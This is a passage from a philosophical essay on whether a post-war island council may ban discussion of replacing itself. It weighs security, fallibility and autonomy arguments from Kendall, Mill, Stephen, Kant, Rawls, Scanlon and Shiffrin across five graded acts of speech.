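Hobbes and Spinoza both reason from what individuals have agreed to. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist at Yale, asked what must be in place before people can agree on anything. In *The “Open Society” and its Fallacies*, Kendall (1960) attacked Mill's demand for complete freedom to argue for any doctrine, however immoral. He also attacked Karl Popper, whose phrase "open society" had become the usual name for a society run on Mill's principles.

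Kendall argues that besides debating, a society has to survive, keep up its religion and pass its beliefs on to the next generation, and that nobody can pursue truth for long in a society that fails at these. He would gladly give a select few the time and money to inquire into whatever they like, with safeguards against abuse, an arrangement much like Plato's assembly before sunrise. But he would not have the whole society treat every question as open. He does not believe people can be indifferent to what their neighbours teach, so he expects that only large-scale coercion could make them act as if they were.

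Kendall predicts that differences will deepen in a society with no official beliefs, because it can't favour any opinion or rally to its defence. The extremes will move apart until each side can hardly bear the other's presence. Eventually people will no longer share the premises they need to discuss anything, and they will settle public questions by violence. Kendall calls this the dispersal of opinion and traces the idea to Rousseau. He also expects the open society to become intolerant, because if all opinions are equally valuable, they may as well be equally worthless, and little is lost when the authorities suppress one.

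Kendall offers the scholarly discipline as a better model. Newcomers have to qualify before they speak, be civil, and assume that earlier researchers were not all fools. The field has an orthodoxy, which anyone may challenge, but challengers should expect obstacles and perhaps some punishment, and if they can't persuade the others they end up isolated or outside. This fairly describes many fields, and they do make discoveries. But an islander shut out of politics still has to obey the council, while a physicist shut out by other physicists can take up another trade. Kendall's scholars can also change the framework itself if they answer the arguments that led people to adopt it, a chance that nobody has under a council that bans the seminar.

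### Present-day defenders

Adrian Vermeule of Harvard is probably the best-known recent advocate of a public creed in American law, which he defended in a 2020 essay for *The Atlantic* and in *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022). He wants judges to drop the assumption that government may not assess the moral worth of public speech. He thinks law should teach good habits and desires, and that people who at first feel coerced will later be grateful. He emphasizes the creed's goodness more than the danger of having none, which means much of the last section's criticism of Conly and the guardians applies to him too.

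Kendall's followers stay closer to the security argument. In the Heritage Foundation's *Willmoore Kendall’s American Affirmation* (2023), Richard Reinsch writes that a republic won't last unless it is prepared to defend its idea of justice and of how citizens should live. He argues that citizens who discover they have no beliefs in common become apathetic, then angry, and stop arguing in a civilised way. Reinsch thinks the real issue in Senator Joseph McCarthy's hearings on communism in the 1950s was whether an American should be allowed to hold communist beliefs at all, even if communism had no chance of success.

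But he rejects the friend-and-enemy politics of "post-liberal" conservatives, a group that usually includes Vermeule, and he doesn't want an elite to define the creed. Kendall trusted ordinary Americans deliberating through their representatives. The American Conservative's *The Fires Foretold* quotes him as inclined to let the communist leader Gus Hall speak nearly anywhere until the American people had the sense to deport him.

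The council would have difficulty adopting this creed, because Reinsch holds that in a republic the people must be the final judge of power. Islanders who believed that might vote to silence one another, but they could hardly let the council stop them from asking whether to keep the council itself.

### Whether the breakdown comes

Part of Kendall's case depends on reading Mill as denying that anyone can know the truth. Mises Wire's *Willmoore Kendall on Mill and Free Speech* answers that Mill needs only the weaker claim that people gain from hearing objections even to what they know. That seems right, but it does not refute Kendall's prediction, since a society could fall apart whatever Mill meant.

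Tony Woodlief argues in *The Fires Foretold* that the American protests and riots of 2020 proved Kendall right. His view has some support. Americans in the two main parties dislike each other much more than they did when Kendall was writing, and in January 2021 a mob attacked the Capitol rather than accept the result of an election. However, Congress certified the result within hours, and the country has continued to decide who governs by voting, even though it has protected subversive advocacy since 1969. Swedes, Danes and the Dutch have argued for generations about abolishing their monarchies without fighting a war over it.

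Kendall's answer is that no society has really adopted Mill's rule, except perhaps Germany for a short time under the Weimar Republic. Weimar is a poor example because it had a law to protect the republic from its enemies, and several German states barred Hitler from public speaking in the 1920s. It also faced the aftermath of a lost war, a ruined currency and mass unemployment. And if every open society that survives is judged not open enough to count, nothing could ever refute his prediction. America's only civil war doesn't support Kendall either, since it came after southern states had made antislavery writing a crime and the House of Representatives had refused for eight years to consider antislavery petitions.

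A more careful defender could say that open societies last because they rely on beliefs they inherited. The German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde argued that the liberal secular state depends on preconditions it cannot itself guarantee. Svensson (2026), in *Religion, Progress, and Intellectual Freedom*, points out that Böckenförde meant this in defence of the liberal state. Svensson also shows that the young Mill shared much of this worry. In 1831 Mill described his own time as having lost its old intellectual authorities without yet finding new ones, and he thought discussion was more likely to weaken error than to discover truth.

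In an 1840 essay on Coleridge, Mill wrote that every lasting political society has had something settled that its members held sacred, which could be the principles of freedom and equality themselves. People might be allowed to dispute it in theory, but nobody expected to see it shaken in practice. This account agrees with Kendall that a society needs a shared creed but removes his reason for the ban, because a belief can hold a society together while remaining open to argument.

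So soon after its war, the island may have nothing settled in that sense, and its council can use Hobbes's argument with more justification than Sweden can. But that justification should weaken with each year of peace. The council will be tempted to credit the ban for the peace, and that claim will be hard to disprove while the ban lasts.

### What the council could forbid

All these writers could leave the reader in act 1 alone, though Hobbes would let the sovereign decide which books are sold. Hobbes would allow the seminar in act 2 only if the sovereign trusted the teacher to supply the correctives. Kendall would be content with the seminar in a university but unhappy with it in the market square. Spinoza would permit it in either place, as long as the teacher argued from reason and told her students to obey the law in the meantime.

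The campaign in act 3 is lawful on the island, so Spinoza has no ground for stopping it. Kendall would want the islanders to decide the matter by deliberation, but he might bar campaigners who reject the beliefs that make deliberation possible. Hobbes would leave the decision to the sovereign, and his remarks on elective kings suggest that the sovereign here is the voters.

Hobbes and Kendall would ban the pamphlet in act 4, and here Spinoza would probably agree with them. A writer who tells readers that force against the council will one day be justified implies that their promise to obey is temporary and that they may decide for themselves when it ends. All three would ban act 5 without hesitation.

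## The case from human fallibility

The security case depends on the council being right that talk endangers the peace, and the welfare case depends on the guardians being right about what is good for people. John Stuart Mill's best-known argument for free discussion, in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), begins with the possibility that such authorities are wrong. The argument doesn't depend on officials being corrupt. Mill imagines a government that agrees with its people completely and silences no one unless they want it to. He still denies it the power to do so, because the best government "has no more title to it than the worst".

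### The argument in steps

Mill summarises his case under four headings, which Finocchiaro, in *Mill’s On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, groups into three sub-arguments. With the assumptions Mill makes along the way written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone may be mistaken, even about the opinions they feel surest of. A silenced opinion may therefore be true.
2. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. The prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth, and people usually find the missing part only when opinions clash.
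3. If the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice. They won't know the reasons for it, and in time they may forget what it means.
4. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone isn't enough, because someone has to argue about what it shows.
5. It is therefore reasonable to rely on a disputed opinion only while others are free to try to refute it.
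6. So silencing an opinion always costs people something, and it also removes the best reason the silencers could have for thinking they are right.

On the island, the silenced opinion is that another order would be better. It could be true even though the council governs well. Mill thinks it more common for each side to have part of the truth. In his political examples, people who favour democracy or aristocracy, property or equality, liberty or discipline each notice something the others neglect, and they stay reasonable largely because they have opponents. The islanders who want to replace the council might be wrong about that but right that nobody has planned for its members growing old.

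Islanders who have only heard the council praised also can't explain why it is better than the alternatives. Mill warns that rulers can seldom shut out discussion entirely, and that once it gets in, beliefs that people can't explain collapse at the first plausible objection. Plato feared the same collapse and wanted to keep such objections from the young, whereas Mill wanted the young to hear them all along.

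Mill wants people to hear these objections from someone who believes them, because teachers tend to present the other side weakly. He also welcomes growing agreement as knowledge improves, and where no real opponents remain, he wants teachers to find a substitute, such as Socratic questioning. Taken alone, this part of the argument might let a council ban its opponents and hire someone to argue their side, though the person hired would have no reason to keep objecting after the council gave a bad answer.

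Mill makes much the same reply to arrangements like Plato's assembly before sunrise. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, but lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. Mill grants that the clergy learned something from this, but he argues that nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory if the objector has no chance to say that it isn't. He also thinks that in the modern world, books the learned can read will reach everyone else.

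### What an assumption of infallibility is

Mill says that all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility. He means that the silencer decides a question for other people without letting them hear what can be said on the other side. Rulers can do this even if they can honestly deny being arrogant. A council member who is certain that the island needs the council does not assume infallibility if she lets the seminar go ahead, while a colleague full of doubts does if he votes to close it. Mill's follower John Morley made a related point in *On Compromise*, that people who believe themselves infallible need not become intolerant.

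Mill's most useful example for the island is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought as wise and kind as any ruler in history. Marcus saw that Roman society was in a bad state and believed that shared reverence for the gods kept it from getting worse. The Christians openly wanted to end that reverence, and he couldn't see what would take its place, so he authorised their persecution out of a sense of duty. Historians doubt how much of the persecution Marcus ordered himself, but the reasoning Mill attributes to him is almost exactly the council's. Mill concludes that people shouldn't punish opinions unless they think themselves wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

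The example shows that a wise and sincere ruler can make this mistake, but not how often rulers make it, because Mill chose a doctrine that later generations honoured, and hardly anyone remembers the bad doctrines that rulers stamped out.

Mill also calls the belief that truth will win despite persecution a "pleasant falsehood" and says that rulers put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. If the council bans the seminar for long enough, it may well end the discussion, and a true opinion could then be lost, perhaps for centuries, until someone rediscovered it in more tolerant times.

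### The reply to usefulness

The council can defend its order by saying that islanders are safer if they believe in it, without claiming that the order is the best. Mill knew this kind of defence well, and thought that people in his time clung to beliefs more because they wouldn't know what to do without them than because they were sure of them.

He replies that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion just as much as its truth does. On the island, someone has to judge whether belief in the council keeps people safe and whether doubt would endanger them. That person could be wrong about either, and the council wants to silence the people who could point out the mistake.

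Mill also rejects a compromise that would let critics argue that their opinion is harmless but not that it is true. He says the truth of an opinion is part of its usefulness. This seems even more plausible for the island than for Mill's own example, religion. A false belief in heaven might comfort someone until they die, but people who falsely believe that the council is the safest government available will go on living under it when they could have a safer one.

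But belief in the council may keep the peace simply because everyone shares it, much as a banknote buys bread because everyone accepts it. Mill attributes to the best men the view that no belief contrary to truth can be really useful, and Niesen (2019), in *Speech, truth and liberty*, finds it implausible that Mill would commit himself to this. Mill doesn't need so strong a claim, because the council could still be wrong about whether the peace depends on this shared belief and whether a different one would work as well.

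### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who had served in the government of India and later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he valued liberty as a means to society's well-being and wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case.

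Stephen denied that people who suppress an opinion must be claiming infallibility. A law against denying that London Bridge exists would be silly, but legislators could pass it without thinking themselves infallible. They may also suppress an opinion because they think it dangerous, without deciding whether it is false. Stephen applied this even to Pontius Pilate, whose duty was to keep the peace in Palestine. If Pilate believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds that keeping the peace required crucifying Jesus, Stephen thought he was right to order it.

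Mill anticipated the main objection. He imagines an opponent who points out that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, that nobody tells them to stop doing either, and who asks why they should hesitate only to suppress dangerous opinions. Mill answers that relying on an opinion because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. A government can fight a war while letting people argue that the war is a mistake, and their arguments may end it. Forbidding those arguments makes it much harder to discover that the ban was a mistake.

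Mill's answer is strongest on questions like the one the council is closing, where people depend heavily on argument. The islanders can't visit the alternative government to see how it works. By contrast, a ban on denying that London Bridge exists would leave nearly all the evidence intact, because anyone in doubt could walk across the bridge.

Stephen could still say that the council might also be wrong to permit the seminar. If that mistake leads to a war, correcting it later won't help the dead. A council that takes its own fallibility seriously might therefore impose a short ban with a fixed end, allow as much criticism of the ban as it can, and reopen the question when the ban ends. This would keep much of the opportunity for correction that Mill demands. His argument seems very strong against closing the question indefinitely, but much weaker against closing it for six months after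 a ceasefire.

### Mobs, tyrants and false reports

Mill uses the corn-dealer example to mark the limit of his own tolerance. He applies it to placards handed round among the mob as well as to speeches, and to the opinion that private property is robbery, a fundamental challenge to an existing order. The test is whether the words, in those circumstances, are a direct instigation to a harmful act. T. M. Scanlon later rebuilt this distinction on the basis of autonomy.

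In a footnote, Mill applies this to political killing. In 1858, after an attempt to assassinate the French emperor Napoleon III, the British government prosecuted people for circulating a defence of tyrannicide, the killing of a tyrant by a private citizen. Mill held that everyone should be free to profess and discuss any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others think it. He thought a government could punish someone for urging a specific killing only if an overt act followed and the urging had probably contributed to it. Even then, only the government under attack could punish them, in self-defence.

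The two passages are not quite consistent. Under the footnote, the authorities must wait for an act before they punish, whereas the speaker outside the corn dealer's house may deserve punishment whether or not the mob acts. Perhaps Mill thought that a pamphlet leaves time to prevent the killing in some other way.

Mill's argument may have another limit, which matters more in everyday politics. On Niesen's reading, Mill gives absolute protection to opinions, including interpretations of facts, but much less to plain statements of fact. In an 1825 essay, the young Mill said that governments must tolerate false opinions because nobody can distinguish them from true ones, but that this is no reason to permit false statements of fact, which a court can check against the evidence. An islander who writes that the council has no right to rule is expressing an opinion, but if she writes that the granary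 is empty when it is full, Mill's argument may not protect her.

This is a serious gap, because a debate about replacing a government is bound to include many such statements, and the council's own courts would decide which are false. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of the utilitarian tradition in which Mill grew up, would have protected more speech, including false accusations against officials if the accuser had some grounds and made them in good faith, because he wanted the press to check those in power.

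### Children, "barbarians" and very wise rulers

Mill's principle of liberty excludes children and what he calls "backward states of society". He considers despotism legitimate for governing "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and one of the despots he names with approval is Akbar, who ruled much of India in the sixteenth century. Akbar is an awkward example because he invited Muslims, Hindus, Christians and others to debate religion at his court, which suggests that at least some of his subjects were capable of discussion.

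Mill's test for this exclusion is whether people have become "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". A ruler far wiser than any islander couldn't claim the exclusion for the whole population on the ground that they are like children next to him, because people don't lose that capacity when someone cleverer takes office. A very wise ruler should also be better at persuading people, and so have less need to compel them.

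Mill thinks that on any question that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge for themselves, but he still wants all hundred to hear the arguments.

The ruler might answer that some questions are so difficult that discussion only makes people's views worse. That could be true, but to know it, he would need evidence of how the islanders reason about those questions, and he can hardly get much without letting them discuss the questions.

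Mill also meant this kind of despotism to end, and he thought that discussing other forms of government helps to end it. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Mill’s Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), he says that a people may be unprepared for good institutions, but that making them want those institutions is part of the preparation. He adds that advocating a form of government is often the only available way to teach people how to run it. A council that bans the campaign because the islanders aren't ready for self-government therefore helps keep them unprepared.

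The council would do better to quote Mill on ancient republics. He grants that small states surrounded by powerful enemies, and in constant danger of foreign attack or internal unrest, may have had reason to regulate their citizens' whole lives. A brief lapse could destroy them, so they could not safely wait for the benefits of freedom. An island just out of a civil war looks much like such a state. Mill makes the remark in passing and contrasts those republics with the larger states of his own day, but he seems to admit that enough danger can outweigh the long-run benefits of liberty.

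### A people with nothing to decide

A wise ruler might allow discussion but keep the final decision, like the good despot who permits a free press in *Considerations on Representative Government*. Mill thought such a ruler would eventually have to yield to a hostile majority or suppress it, and that until he yielded, people could never forget that they spoke only with his permission.

Suppose the despot suppresses the opposition and goes on governing well. Mill then objects mainly to the effect on the people. Few will take the trouble to think about public questions if their thinking can't affect anything. A few scholars will study science and officials will learn the maxims of their trade, but everyone else will turn to making money and decorating their private lives. They will also stop caring about a country they can do nothing for, and Mill repeats an old saying that a despotism has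 at most one patriot, the despot himself.

He even says that, in a country at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because people under it lose the energy to resist. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius. If this is right, it should worry a council that cares about safety, because its present members will eventually die, and islanders who have never discussed how to choose a government will find it hard to recognise a bad one.

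Mill offers little evidence for this beyond Greek and Roman history, and part of his own argument counts against it. He grants that a despot may educate his people, and predicts that people with a real education will demand control of their own affairs, as the French philosophers did after the Jesuits had taught them. Educated people, then, don't stay passive, but this doesn't help the council, which would have to choose between keeping the islanders ignorant and facing their demand for a say.

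Mill accepts a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever is keeping the nation from being free. His examples are Solon, who reformed Athens, and Pittacus, who is said to have ruled Mytilene for ten years and then resigned. The council could have defended its rule in this way when it ended the war, but that defense gets weaker with every year the council prevents discussion of the vote that could replace it.

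### How much the argument proves

Mill shows that silencing an opinion nearly always does some harm. As a utilitarian, he also needs to show that this harm is greater than the harm the opinion would do, but he says very little about the latter in the chapter. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, explains this omission by reading the argument as a defence of a general rule. The rule covers only what Mill calls "thought and discussion", roughly the reasoned exchange of opinions on matters of general interest, and Mill defends it on the grounds that absolute protection for this whole category does more good than harm. Blasi points out that Mill never considers that a newspaper might endanger corn dealers more than a speaker does, because it reaches far more people.

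A rule that works in one society may not work in another. Mill wrote for Britain, where he expected the government to use its press laws against political discussion only during a temporary panic about insurrection. The council could accept his rule for Britain but reject it for an island where the last quarrel over government ended in famine. Mill would presumably answer that every government thinks its case is exceptional, which is a good reason to have a rule. He found it strange that people accept the arguments for free discussion but object to applying them in extreme cases.

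Mill gives the council a better reply when he admits that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, because they reject a truth more fiercely when an opponent says it. He expects calmer bystanders to benefit, but an island whose old factions are still angry may have too few of them.

Blasi raises a similar doubt about modern audiences. People online can easily avoid the best arguments against their views, the companies that choose what they see are looking for clicks, and anyone can drown out an opponent with noise. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear*, however, argues that if Mill's low opinion of human nature is right, there is good reason to tolerate a great deal of false and even hateful speech, because censors have the same failings as everyone else.

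### Verdicts on the five acts

Mill would not interfere with the reader in act 1. He would keep the seminar in act 2 open to anyone, preferably with a speaker who actually wants another order. He would encourage the campaign in act 3 because it teaches the islanders how to run whatever government they choose.

Mill would let the pamphlet in act 4 circulate because it argues for a doctrine, that force will one day be justified. He might think differently if the writer named a councillor to kill and someone then tried it, or if the writer's friends handed out copies to an angry crowd at the door of the council hall. Mill would let the council punish the speaker in act 5, who is instigating an attack.

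Stephen would probably agree about acts 1 and 5, since he wanted the law to respect privacy scrupulously and did not object to using force to keep order. His view of the other three would depend on how dangerous the island was at the time. He could accept the council closing the seminar in the month after the ceasefire but expect it to allow the same seminar five years later.

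## The case from autonomy

Mill's argument would be much weaker against a council that never made mistakes. Some philosophers think even such a council would wrong the islanders by banning inquiry into who should govern, because people are entitled to make up their own minds about it. If so, the council can't justify the ban merely by showing that its answer is correct. The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, who lived under a monarchy and thought subjects must never rebel against it.

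### Argue, but obey

In "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant describes most people as immature through their own fault. They could think without guidance, but they lack the courage and find it comfortable to let a book, a pastor and a doctor think for them. Their guardians encourage this by warning them that it is dangerous to walk alone. Kant thinks the danger is small, since people would learn to walk after a few falls. The council would reply that the danger is large on the island, where the last attempt to do without guidance led to civil war.

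Kant argues that enlightenment requires only the freedom to make "public use" of one's reason, which means addressing the reading public as a scholar. "Private use" is the use someone makes of reason in an official post, and the government may restrict it tightly. An army officer must carry out an order he thinks foolish, but he may publish an article about the army's mistakes. A citizen must pay his taxes, and the state can punish him for insolent complaints when payment is due, but he may write that a tax is unjust.

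This has an odd result for the seminar in act 2. If the council employs the teacher, her classes are a private use of reason, however many people attend, so the council may tell her what to teach. But it may not stop her from publishing the same lectures as a book.

Kant praises Frederick II of Prussia as the one ruler who says, "Argue as much as you want and about what you want, but obey!" He adds that Frederick can say this because he has a large and disciplined army, and that a republic would not dare to say it. The island's council might argue that it is in the same position as a republic.

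### The kind father and the free pen

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant calls paternal government the greatest despotism anyone could conceive. Under such a government, a benevolent ruler treats subjects as a father treats young children. The subjects must wait for him to decide how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness to be happy at all, so they have no rights. Kant thinks people disagree too much about happiness for anyone to impose one version of it on the rest.

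The council could answer that it is protecting the peace and has no theory of happiness. Kant partly supports this answer, because he lets the head of state alone judge which measures the commonwealth needs to stay strong and stable. He also argues that subjects may not resist even a tyrant, because rebels destroy the only condition in which anyone can have rights.

Kant thinks subjects may not use force against their ruler, so they must have freedom of the pen, which he calls the only safeguard of their rights. They must be able to say publicly which of the ruler's measures they consider unjust. A ruler who needed no such advice would have to be divinely inspired. Kant also thinks that teaching a ruler to fear independent thought teaches him to distrust his own power and hate his people.

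Some of this is an argument from fallibility, like Mill's, but Varden (2010), in *A Kantian Conception of Free Speech*, also finds an argument about what makes an authority public. On her reading, a public authority differs from a powerful private person because it acts on behalf of all its citizens, and it cannot do so while forbidding them to criticise it. Kant also held that people who merely communicate their thoughts, even false ones, usually violate nobody's rights, because listeners can decide whether to believe them. (He made exceptions for defamation and for lies told to get someone to sign a contract.) So if a council silences the teacher, it uses force against someone who has not used force against anyone.

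Sweet (2023), in *Kant on Free Speech*, puts more weight on the ruler's mistakes. A legislator may know the right principle and still apply it badly, and Kant thought people learn to apply principles well only by reasoning with others. She quotes an earlier essay in which Kant says that a power that stops people communicating their thoughts also takes away their freedom to think. If that is true, the council protects little of the islanders' freedom to think by letting them study constitutions alone at home.

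### A passage that seems to forbid the question

Kant limits freedom of the pen by requiring it to respect the existing constitution. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he goes further and says that a people should not inquire, with a practical aim, into the origin of the supreme authority over it. He thinks asking whether that authority began with a real contract or a seizure of power is pointless for people who already live under law, and dangerous to the state. If a subject reasons his way to resistance, Kant says, the authorities may rightly punish or expel him.

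This closely resembles the council's own ban, yet Kant had earlier said that the public use of reason must always be free. Interpreters usually reconcile the two by stressing the words "with a practical aim". Varden takes Kant's target to be sedition, meaning speech intended to help subvert the government or start a revolution. She distinguishes this from criticising the government or discussing theories of government, both of which he protects. Sweet treats public criticism as Kant's substitute for revolution, the lawful way for a state to become more just. On these readings, a historian may write that the council took power by force, and a philosopher may describe a better constitution, but neither may tell the islanders to stop obeying.

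The passage is also about the origins of power, and an islander can ask whether an elected assembly would be more just without asking how the council got its power. Kant accepted that a defective constitution sometimes needs changing, though he wanted the sovereign to make the change through reform.

This reconciliation is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the speaker's purpose. A nervous council will say that nobody runs a seminar on replacing the government out of curiosity alone, and it will often be right.

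### Orders that don't guarantee free speech

Kant treats free speech as a test of whether any legal order is legitimate, and he applies this test to monarchies as well as republics. Niesen (2018), in *Kant and Rawls on Free Speech in Autocracies*, points out that Rawls does not extend his own standard this way. Rawls would protect even revolutionary doctrine in a democracy, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argues that liberal societies should fully recognise some societies that don't guarantee free speech.

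Rawls calls these societies "decent". They are peaceful, respect basic human rights, and consult their people through the groups they belong to. Members may dissent during consultation, and officials must reply sincerely. Rawls says that if officials refused to listen because they thought the dissenters incompetent, the society would be a paternalistic regime and not a decent one. But dissent must stay within the society's basic idea of justice. The island might qualify as decent if its council heard complaints from every village and answered them honestly, even if the council never allowed a campaign for its own removal.

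But Rawls is mainly asking how liberal countries should treat other countries. A foreign government might have good reason to leave the island alone while an islander has good reason to object to the ban. Niesen thinks Rawls could and should borrow a protected core of speech about rights and justice from Kant's account of autocracies. An islander could then say publicly that the council had wronged her. It is less clear whether she could also argue for a different constitution, though a long enough discussion of whether the council treats people justly would probably lead to that argument.

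### Scanlon's Millian Principle

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), T. M. Scanlon tried to derive a firm rule from autonomy. He called it the Millian Principle. Instead of listing protected kinds of speech, it forbids a government to justify a legal restriction by either of his two kinds of harm, even when the harm is real and would not have happened without the speech:

- **Clause (a):** the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs as a result of what someone expressed.
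- **Clause (b):** the harm done by people who act on what someone expressed, when the only connection is that it led them to believe the act was worth doing, or made them more inclined to believe it.

Scanlon begins with Wolff's problem of how an autonomous person can accept a state's authority. His idea of autonomy is weaker than Wolff's, since his autonomous person can be coerced and can think there is good reason to obey the law. He holds that a government is legitimate only if its citizens could recognise its authority while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting.

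Autonomous citizens know that they will sometimes get things wrong. The argument for clause (a) is that if they let the state protect them from false beliefs, they would have to rely on its judgement about which beliefs are false and would give up the means of checking it. Clause (b) concerns obedience. Autonomous citizens can let the state punish people who break a law, but they can't also let it forbid anyone to argue for breaking the law, because they would lose what they need to judge whether the law deserves obedience.

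Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the objection that people always decide with incomplete information and remain autonomous anyway. But Scanlon is concerned with the state's reasons, not how much people end up knowing. One library might have no books on foreign constitutions because it ran out of money, and another because the council wanted readers to stay content. Scanlon's objection applies only to the second, even if their shelves are identical.

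On the island, the principle rules out most of the council's case against the seminar. The council may not restrict it on the grounds that students will come away with mistaken ideas (clause (a)) or that they will be persuaded and later take up arms (clause (b)). The council may still move a seminar that blocks the harbour road. It may also stop the pamphleteer from printing a plan of the armoury, because Scanlon does not protect people who supply the means of doing harm. His example was a recipe for home-made nerve gas. The line between means and reasons is not always clear, since someone who tells a bank robber which bank has poor locks seems to provide both.

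Scanlon has more trouble than most people with the call to storm the hall in act 5. He allows the state to punish someone who shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre or passes a signal to fellow conspirators, so the council could stop a speaker who works the crowd into a frenzy or gives an agreed order to attack. But if she calmly persuades her listeners, with arguments, to storm the hall tonight, the harm comes about in the way clause (b) describes. The council apparently may not use that harm as a reason to silence her, and would have to wait for the crowd to move.

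More generally, when deciding whether to close the seminar, the council would have to disregard any deaths in a war that the seminar persuaded people to start. It could punish the fighters, but that might be too late. According to the MIT notes, Scanlon allowed that something else can sometimes outweigh the value of having a just state. So the council might be right to close the seminar in a bad enough emergency, but it could not claim an authority that autonomous people would accept.

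### What Scanlon gave up and what he kept

Scanlon abandoned this derivation within a decade. He set out his main doubts in his 1979 article "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression", and Godfrey-Smith (2026) quotes some of them in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. The principle seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising and the ban on cigarette advertisements on television. Goldman's jury rules are a similar case. Scanlon also asked why a society should accept unlimited harm of these two kinds for the sake of free expression.

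Scanlon replaced autonomy with the interests people have as speakers, audiences and bystanders. Speakers want to influence policy and the customs of their society, audiences want information, and everyone benefits from healthy politics. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) begins one passage with "A rant: Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He complains that people use the word to mean a capacity to make good decisions, a kind of liberty, and responsibility for one's own beliefs, the last of which is what he had meant.

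He kept the part that matters most to the teacher, since he agrees that a ban on restrictions based on false belief is not too strong if it covers only discussion of how people are to govern themselves. Citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about political questions, and a government that can suppress political error clearly threatens that interest.

The later rule has a different basis, however. In 1972 the rule followed from what legitimate authority is, so the council's character could not affect it. The later rule depends partly on what governments are likely to do with such a power, so the council could try to show that it would use the power well. Proving its honesty would not help it much, because an honest council would still remove the arguments an islander needs to disagree with it. But Scanlon states the surviving rule in terms of false beliefs, which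 corresponds to clause (a). A council that fears a war is relying on the kind of harm in clause (b), and the later theory seems to let it argue for restriction on that ground, which the earlier theory did not.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon's central idea was good. He keeps the special importance of making up one's own mind, drops the Kantian theory behind it, and applies the result to institutions and social norms as well as states. He admits that without Kant it is harder to explain why autonomy shouldn't be weighed against other goods. He is still inclined to resist case-by-case weighing, partly because he doesn't trust the people who would do it. That reason is weaker for an islander who trusts her council.

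### Thinkers, and the insult in paternalism

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin bases free speech on each person's interest in the free development and operation of their mind. As Scanlon (2011) explains in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, she argues that people need to put their thoughts into words partly so that they can examine them and decide whether they really hold them. Banning a seminar would therefore harm the teacher as a thinker, even if her students learned nothing from her. Shiffrin makes no basic distinction between talk about politics and talk about art, illness or God.

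She also holds that the reason behind a policy can be enough to condemn it. Scanlon gives the example of a government that neglects public education because it is safer to keep the masses uneducated. The library that kept its readers content could be criticized on the same grounds, even though it banned nothing.

Scanlon finds the theory too high-minded because people usually want true beliefs for particular purposes. An islander who asks about the grain reserve may just be worried about winter. He also points out that someone who insults a neighbour or gives orders to a criminal gang is expressing the contents of a mind, so the theory needs another way to decide which speech to protect. He suspects that Shiffrin's argument is really about freedom of thought. Freedom of thought alone would protect the reader in act 1, but anyone who accepts Kant's view that people think well only in company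 would have to extend it to the seminar.

In a 2000 article, Shiffrin also argued that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist takes over a matter that is properly someone else's to decide, believing they will judge or handle it better than that person. This is insulting even when it turns out well. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), likewise traces the wrong to a negative judgement about someone's ability to run their own life. He thinks the paternalist fails to treat an adult as a free and equal citizen.

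Under Dworkin's definition, the council could escape the charge of paternalism by saying it wants to protect the neighbours. Shiffrin's definition is broader because it does not require the paternalist to aim at the other person's own good. Under her definition, the council acts paternalistically if it takes over a decision that belongs to the islanders, and the island's law gives them a vote on who governs.

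Conly could reply that saying islanders reason badly is no insult if everybody does. But the council exempts itself from that judgement if its members keep discussing the constitution in their own meetings. Hobbes offers the council a better defence. Two factions may arm themselves because each has good reason to fear the other. A council that bans a campaign only to prevent this need not think anyone's judgement is poor, so the charge of insult has little force against it.

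### Filtering out manipulation

A ruler who took autonomy seriously might want to restrict speech to protect people's judgement from lies and tricks. Kant would be reluctant, because he thinks the victim of a lie could have refused to believe it. Scanlon's 1972 theory allows more restriction, because it protects speech that moves people by pointing out what they take to be good reasons, and that protection doesn't cover tricks that work in some other way.

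Godfrey-Smith says that a government could perhaps ban disinformation, in the sense of deliberate falsehood, if it had a reliable way to detect insincerity, because liars destroy the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. He opposes such a ban in practice, since insincerity in politics is hard to detect and the bodies that would look for it often have an interest in the result. He makes no similar concession for honest error. If anyone could detect falsehood directly, he says, there would be little need to discuss factual questions.

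Respect for autonomy therefore allows some filtering. The council could reasonably act against forged letters, or against one man who pretends to be fifty people, and it would matter little whether clerks or software found them. It would have a far weaker case for calling the seminar manipulative, partly because the council is a party to any dispute about its own replacement. Scanlon made a similar point about advertising, where the standards of truth are fairly clear and a government is less partisan between competing firms than between political rivals.

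### Promising not to ask

Perhaps the islanders themselves could vote after the war never to discuss their form of government again. Then nobody would be treating them as children.

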